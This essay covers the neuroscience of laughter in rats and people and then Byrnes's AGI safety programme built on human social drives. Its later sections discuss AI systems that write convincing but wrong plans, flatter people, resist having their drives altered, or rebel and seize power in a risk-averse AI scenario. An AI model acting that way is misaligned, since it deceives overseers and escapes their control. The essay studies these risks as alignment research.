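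Part of the evidence for the tuberal region comes from people. Some patients with epilepsy have gelastic seizures, brief fits of uncontrollable laughter, and stimulating the tuberal region can also cause bursts of laughter. Brain scans add a little more support. Science in the Classroom mentions a study in which ticklish laughter activated the lateral hypothalamus, along with several other regions.

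However, activity in many parts of the brain can make people laugh. According to *A clinical evaluation of gelastic and dacrystic seizures*, laughing seizures can result from damage to the frontal and temporal lobes, the insula and the limbic system, as well as the hypothalamus. *Ictal laughter induced by repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in stroke patients* describes two patients who laughed when doctors applied magnetic pulses over the left motor cortex. They stopped when the doctors moved the coil away and began again when it returned. *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations* notes that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, can make Parkinson's patients laugh. A place where stimulation produces laughter may contain the circuit that controls laughter, feed into it or carry its output.

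Removing part of the brain is a better test of whether an animal needs it to play. Rats whose cortex has been surgically removed still play in much the same way as other rats. Gloveli and colleagues call the effects of such damage subtle compared with those of blocking the PAG. This is good evidence that the basic circuitry for play lies below the cortex. It is weaker evidence about laughter, because Byrnes found no direct measurement of whether these rats still chirp as they play, though he guesses that they do.

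An intact cortex can start the chirps. When Ishiyama and Brecht passed small currents through the deep layers of the cortex's touch area in rats that nobody was tickling, the rats began to chirp within 50 to 100 milliseconds. A delay that short leaves time for only a few steps between the cortex and the chirp.

### The experiment that could find it

Byrnes proposes starting from the play neurons in the lateral PAG and tracing their inputs. Researchers would inject a tracer there, which nerve endings would take up and carry back along their fibres to the cell bodies, showing which neurons send signals to the region. Researchers would then study each group of these neurons to see what excites it and what it does. Byrnes adds that somebody may already have done the tracing without his noticing.

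The tracing would probably turn up many groups of neurons that have nothing to do with play, because the PAG has many other jobs. Most of the work would therefore come afterwards. If Byrnes is right, one group should receive both ingredients and become active when B outweighs A. Switching it on in a resting rat should produce chirps, and switching it off during tickling should stop them while leaving the rat able to flee and give alarm calls. If researchers studied every major input to the play neurons and none behaved like this, Byrnes would have to move the rule into the PAG or give it up.

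A 2025 study, *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats*, found hypothalamic neurons involved in rats' response to tickling. After researchers tickled young rats for ten days, the rats approached human hands and preferred places where they had been tickled. Both behaviors depended on neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that respond to the hormone oxytocin. The oxytocin probably came from another part of the hypothalamus, the supraoptic nucleus. These findings help explain why a rat comes to like the person who tickles it. Byrnes's proposed circuit would control when the rat chirps, so it could be in a different place.

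Brecht's laboratory plans to look for similar activity in the lateral PAG of other species and to test whether changing young rats' play habits affects how the region develops. If the region developed normally regardless of how the rats played, that would support Byrnes's claim that the genome specifies the circuit.

### Laughter that starts in the cortex

Most of this evidence comes from rats, and a recent account of human laughter emphasises quite different parts of the brain. *The Neural Basis of Laughter* (Bownds, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a review by Caruana and Scott, who propose two systems. One includes areas that control speech and produces the deliberate laughter of conversation. The other, an older network in the cingulate and temporal regions, is the "gateway" for spontaneous laughter. Columbia Gorge News lists the older network's main parts as the pregenual anterior cingulate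 cortex, the nucleus accumbens and the temporal pole.

Much of their evidence comes from patients who were awake while doctors stimulated their brains to plan epilepsy surgery. The stimulation sometimes accidentally made patients laugh, and they could immediately say what they felt. This is direct evidence that activity in these regions can cause laughter. But the regions may still need help from the hypothalamus, and doctors planning an operation stimulate only the places that interest them.

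The review may be compatible with Byrnes's theory, even though all three regions belong to the Learning Subsystem and he puts the rule for laughter in the Steering Subsystem. In his account of jokes, laughter also starts with thoughts in the cortex. A network that detects something funny and sends signals down to an inborn controller would fit both accounts. Caruana and Scott describe pathways that link the cortex with deeper regions, and the word "gateway" suggests that part of the process happens elsewhere.

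They also agree with Byrnes about the origin of laughter. According to Gizmodo's *Your Brain Has Separate Circuits for Belly Laughs and Polite Chuckles*, they suggest that the pathway for spontaneous laughter is ancient and not exclusive to humans, since other mammals make laughter-like sounds when they play. The separate system they describe for deliberate laughter also fits Byrnes's view that people add voluntary effort to most of their loud laughs.

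The two accounts would conflict if the cingulate network could produce spontaneous laughter without going through the hypothalamus. Byrnes's rule might then still apply to a tickled rat but explain little about why a person laughs at a joke. Researchers could check whether such a direct route is possible in rats by stimulating the cortex, as Ishiyama and Brecht did, while switching off whichever hypothalamic neurons the tracing had identified. If the chirps stopped, the cortex would be acting through those neurons. If they continued, the cortex would have another way to produce them, and the rule would cover only part of laughter even in rats.

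## Why an AI safety researcher studied laughter

Byrnes studied laughter as practice for the harder problem of how inborn rules in the brain give people motives such as compassion. He wants to solve that problem in case someone builds brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI with human-level general ability and learning algorithms like the brain's.

### The argument for studying human drives

In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes argues that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that someone will eventually figure out how it works or reinvent something similar. An AI built that way would learn by reinforcement. The reward function, a part of its code, would score what happens as good or bad, and the AI would learn to pursue whatever scored well.

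Programmers could put anything they liked in an AI's reward function, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what would produce good motives. Researchers today try something obvious, and if the AI misbehaves they switch it off, change the code and try again. He expects this method to fail catastrophically once an AI is too capable for people to control. Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) that an AI rewarded when people like its plans for making AI safe would learn to write convincing plans, whether or not they were correct. Experts already disagree about which plans are sound, so some experts must have been convinced by bad ones.

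People's innate drives are a reward function too, and at least a few people turn out wise and kind. Byrnes takes this as evidence that such a reward function can work. He thinks that if people can bring about a good future, AIs sufficiently like them should be able to as well, and that if people can't, humanity is lost whatever anyone does. He therefore wants to learn how the drives behind compassion and similar motives work, and write something like them into an AI.

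The words "sufficiently like people" matter because human drives have their usual effects in someone who has a human body, thinks at human speed, and lives among others strong enough to push back. An AGI might meet none of these conditions, and at the end of 2025 Byrnes called this probably his biggest concern about the plan.

Byrnes used laughter as an easy example of an inborn rule. In *A Theory of Laughter* he estimated that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds to low thousands of neuron groups that carry out such rules. He expected the rule for laughter to be much simpler than the rule for wanting status, if people have an inborn drive for status at all. He warned that laughter itself was not directly important for AI safety, since future AGIs given his laughter circuit might simply laugh while they killed him, his family and everyone else. He called the essay "mainly just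 a warm-up" for subjects such as compassion and friendship.

One reader of the essay disagreed, arguing that humour would help an AGI develop curiosity and eventually empathy. The reader gave no mechanism for the step to empathy, and Byrnes's rule doesn't contain one. Its two ingredients concern the stakes for whoever is laughing, so it applies to cruel people as easily as to kind ones.

### How compassion might work

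Byrnes published his proposed explanation of compassion in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in November 2024. The laughter essay did not lead directly to it. According to his review of 2024, also called *My AGI safety research*, he had suspected for years that social instincts depend on brief simulations of other people's feelings, but had no example of an instinct that worked this way. In late 2023 he guessed that people have an inborn drive to feel liked and admired, and he spent most of the next year working out how the brain could produce it. He cites the laughter essay as a simpler example of the kind of answer he wanted, a short rule that fits behaviour, evolution and the brain.

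Compassion is harder to explain because it depends on what somebody else feels. The concepts that the cortex learns are a huge number of unlabelled patterns. If a colleague tells you that your sister is in hospital, some of those patterns become active, but they carry no label that the hypothalamus could read as "someone I love is in pain". Byrnes's solution has four parts:

1. **Detecting a person.** Circuits in the brainstem react to simple cues such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another member of my species".
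2. **Extending the signal to thoughts.** Small learning circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn which thoughts tend to come just before an inborn signal. They can then set off that signal themselves, so the thought of an absent friend can also switch on the person signal.
3. **Controlling what the brain learns.** When a spider appears while you are daydreaming about a singer, the brainstem drags your attention to the spider before the learning circuits update. You learn to be afraid of spiders and not of the singer.
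4. **Reading the other person's feelings.** When the person signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Some of the learning circuits have learned to recognise your own distress. They still respond to the idea of distress, but at that moment the idea is about the other person. The hypothalamus receives the distress signal together with the person signal, and can treat the distress as someone else's.

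Byrnes says this simulation may be just a learned association between your idea of a person and a feeling such as stress. It covers only feelings, not what the other person sees or thinks, because the hypothalamus could not use the information that, for example, your friend is looking at a saxophone.

The hypothalamus then has to turn the other person's feeling into a reward. Byrnes proposes two more signals for this. One registers whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other is a quick burst of physiological arousal that registers how much the encounter matters. Simplified, the rule is a multiplication:

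reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose, with invented numbers, your neighbour and your boss are both friends (+1) and look equally unhappy (−2). If meeting the neighbour produces an arousal of 1 and meeting the boss an arousal of 4, their unhappiness gives you rewards of −2 and −8. Both feel bad, but you will try much harder to cheer up the boss. If a rival you count as an enemy (−1) looks just as unhappy and your arousal is 2, the reward is +4, and you enjoy their unhappiness.

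To Byrnes's surprise, the same circuit explained the drive to feel liked. People who make eye contact with you, or walk up and say hello, set off your person signal strongly, and at that moment they are usually thinking about you. So you often learn to want them to feel good about you in particular. Byrnes now thinks people want admiration most from those who make an encounter feel high-stakes, not from those they admire, as he previously thought. For example, his nine-year-old son longed for his parents to laugh at his jokes but hardly cared about the opinion of a four-year-old who idolised him.

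### What carried over from laughter

Both rules use arousal as the brain's measure of high stakes, and in both, arousal can be too strong. In the laughter rule, too much evidence of danger cuts off the evidence of safety. In the 2024 proposal, very strong arousal can feel bad by itself, because the hypothalamus treats an extremely high-stakes situation as bad unless there is evidence that it is good. Both rules also need learned circuits to carry the meaning of words and thoughts to the hypothalamus. The friend-or-enemy signal has an effect like that of trust in tickling, since the same act can be welcome or unwelcome depending on who does it.

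Byrnes's laughter rule mainly produces a sound, while the compassion circuit produces reward, which changes what a person wants from then on. Compassion is therefore far more relevant to an AI's motives. This difference also reveals a gap in the earlier work. In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes defines an innate drive as a circuit that causes reward or punishment and uses the laughter rule to illustrate the drive to play, but that rule includes no reward.

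The compassion circuit has less evidence behind it than the laughter rule. Byrnes hasn't found its neurons either, and he calls this part speculative and oversimplified at best. He cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. The result fits a friend-or-enemy signal but, as he says, the rats needn't be simulating each other's feelings. They might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

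Byrnes's proposal makes one prediction that researchers could test fairly easily. People with weak arousal, such as thrill-seekers, may barely react to a stranger in the distance but still react to someone who looks them in the eye. Compared with the average person, they should therefore put more weight on being admired relative to other people's suffering. Byrnes had not checked this, and he considers the prediction weak because many other things affect personality.

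### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In 2025 Byrnes divided the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want your friend to be happy | Approval Reward: you want your friend to think well of you |
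| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward is the source of much kindness, but it can also lead people to neglect those who suffer. A friend's pain is unpleasant to think about, and you can stop the discomfort by helping or by thinking about something else. You can also persuade yourself that the friend is doing fine, doesn't matter much, or is an enemy. Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever keep thinking about someone's suffering than that they avoid it. He thinks they keep thinking about it partly because of Approval Reward, which makes them enjoy seeing themselves as someone others would admire for their compassion.

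Sympathy Reward alone could also make a powerful AI dangerous. An AI that cared only about pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this in people by making them want to respect other people's wishes and live up to their own standards. He argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that an ordinary reward would not have the same effect. If you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed your robot following a rule, the robot would learn to want you to notice it following rules, but not to take pride in following them when nobody was watching.

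### Where the programme stood in July 2026

By the time of his *Notes*, Byrnes wanted to give an AGI something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two that concern enemies. The programmers could do this by permanently setting the friend-or-enemy signal to "friend". But he noted that if an AI recognises other people's feelings through its own, one that has never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. The AI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter doubted that the friendly half of the circuit could develop without the hostile half, and expected a more capable AI to resist attempts to separate them.

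Byrnes does not include play among the four rewards. He lists it in a footnote with love, lust, loneliness and the wish to be feared. He thinks these drives probably have their own circuits, but he sees basically no use for them in making AI safe. His design therefore would not include the laughter circuit even if someone found it.

Byrnes discusses three ways that copying the two friendly rewards could go wrong. One is that an AI might care about the wrong things. It might ignore people as most people ignore bacteria, for example, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He would use ordinary face and speech recognition software to direct its sympathy towards people. But people can stop caring about others even when they recognise them as human, so good recognition would solve only part of this problem.

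Byrnes also worries that honesty and helpfulness may depend on some chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed, but a superintelligent AI could be certain that nobody ever would. Yet he notices that he worries about being caught even in lies that nobody would mind, and is happy to annoy people when he's sure he's right. He concludes that he is protecting his self-image as an honest person, and that this kind of motive can survive great power if it develops in the right way. His evidence is thin, consisting mostly of introspection and the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, but who never had the power over others that a superintelligent AI would have.

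Finally, one motive might override the other. An AI that wanted maximum pleasure but also respected social norms could slowly change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes answers that a far-sighted AI would notice this and object to it. He adds that a Sympathy Reward could be strong enough to overwhelm everything else or too weak to have any effect, so some strength in between should be about right. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that he doesn't know the right strength. A strength that works at one level of ability might also fail when the AI becomes more capable.

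Partly because of these worries, his favourite plan is an AGI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options to people, who would decide what to do. He would give it this temperament by making confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful for it. He thinks a strong private pleasure tends to become a source of pride, as when someone who loves wine becomes a proud connoisseur. An AI that loved understanding might therefore come to take pride in honesty and clarity. An AI that wanted a particular person's approval would more likely learn to seem honest, because that is easier to learn than being honest.

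Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. An AI that acted alone to protect the world would need even better values, because nobody could overrule it. An AI that just helped people with their own projects would probably flatter them, and most of them would not be working on the danger. The main weakness of his plan is that people might not believe what the AI told them. Nobody knows how long to keep training the AI's gut reactions, either. If training continues, new situations will eventually make the training signals misleading, and if it stops, the old reactions will lose their meaning as the AI's understanding changes.

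Byrnes next planned to study why people's personalities differ. If differences in the strength of innate drives explain much of the variation, those differences might show which drive strengths tend to produce an honest adult and which a manipulative one.

### Are human drives the right place to look?

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, supports studying the brain's steering system to learn how evolution built its reward function. His support lends the programme some weight, but it isn't independent, because Byrnes thanks him as a collaborator and test reader. Both men also favour mapping the brain's connections in detail. Byrnes thinks a complete map of a mouse brain could be years rather than decades away, and it would help researchers look for the circuits he has only guessed at.

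Some commenters think that people are born with fewer social drives than Byrnes supposes and learn the rest. He replies that learning alone would remove compassion. If only your own pain counted as bad, you would soon learn that other people's pain doesn't hurt you, and any early tendency to confuse the two would fade. You might still learn to be kind because it benefits you, but a very powerful AI would lose that reason. His reply is strong on compassion but weaker as a defence of a long list of drives. Byrnes has himself shortened the list by deriving the wish to be liked, which he once treated as a separate drive, from the compassion circuit.

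The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions a different step, arguing that an AI's motives don't have to be human-like to be safe, because an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, researchers can make AI safe without understanding compassion. Byrnes has considered directly giving an AGI motives that aren't human-like, such as a desire to obey the law. He worries that they would not last, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning and meet situations unlike any in its training. He also finds it unnerving that no agent with such motives has ever existed. But his own plan has the same problem with new situations, so human-like motives have a clear advantage only if experience with people remains a good guide to how a superintelligent AI will behave.

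A commenter on the *Notes* proposed another alternative, an AI that strongly prefers a small certain payment to a gamble. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley develop this idea in *Risk-Averse AIs*. Such an AI would cooperate with people instead of trying to seize power, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied with the example of a company that asks such an AI how to stop a rival from releasing a deadly AI. If the company's AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of getting everything it wants. If it gives honest advice, people may reject it, and the rival's AI then destroys everyone. Unless people are more than 50% likely to accept the advice, honesty is worse for the AI than rebellion. If it flatters them with a bad plan, it at least collects its payment before the disaster.

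The commenter answered that people could raise the chance of success by letting the AI carry out its plan without having to persuade them. Byrnes objected that an unchecked AI could take whatever it wanted without risk, so the payment would no longer give it a reason to cooperate. The commenter maintained that the plan could still work but agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw in it.

### The objection from language models

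This work matters most if advanced AI turns out to be brain-like, but the AI systems that have advanced fastest are large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text that people have written and have no counterpart of a hypothalamus. Byrnes answers that nobody knows which kind of AI will reach human-level generality, so some researchers should prepare for the brain-like kind, which gets much less attention. More boldly, he guesses that language models will stop improving before they become what he means by AGI, something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. In December 2025 he joked that this would happen any day now, while conceding that it had not happened yet.

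He continued to defend this view in 2026. In March, he argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitating others cannot give a system the ability to keep learning. In July, he published *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (reinforcement learning). If both claims are right, language models lack an ability that people use all their lives, and more training of the same kind won't provide it.

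Byrnes expects language models to become ever more amazing tools, so impressive results from them don't refute him by themselves. But the longer they improve without the plateau he predicts, the weaker his guess looks. This weakens his cautious answer less than his bolder one, because preparing for brain-like AGI can be worthwhile even if it is the less likely kind. The less likely it becomes, though, the more the case for his work depends on how few other people are doing it.
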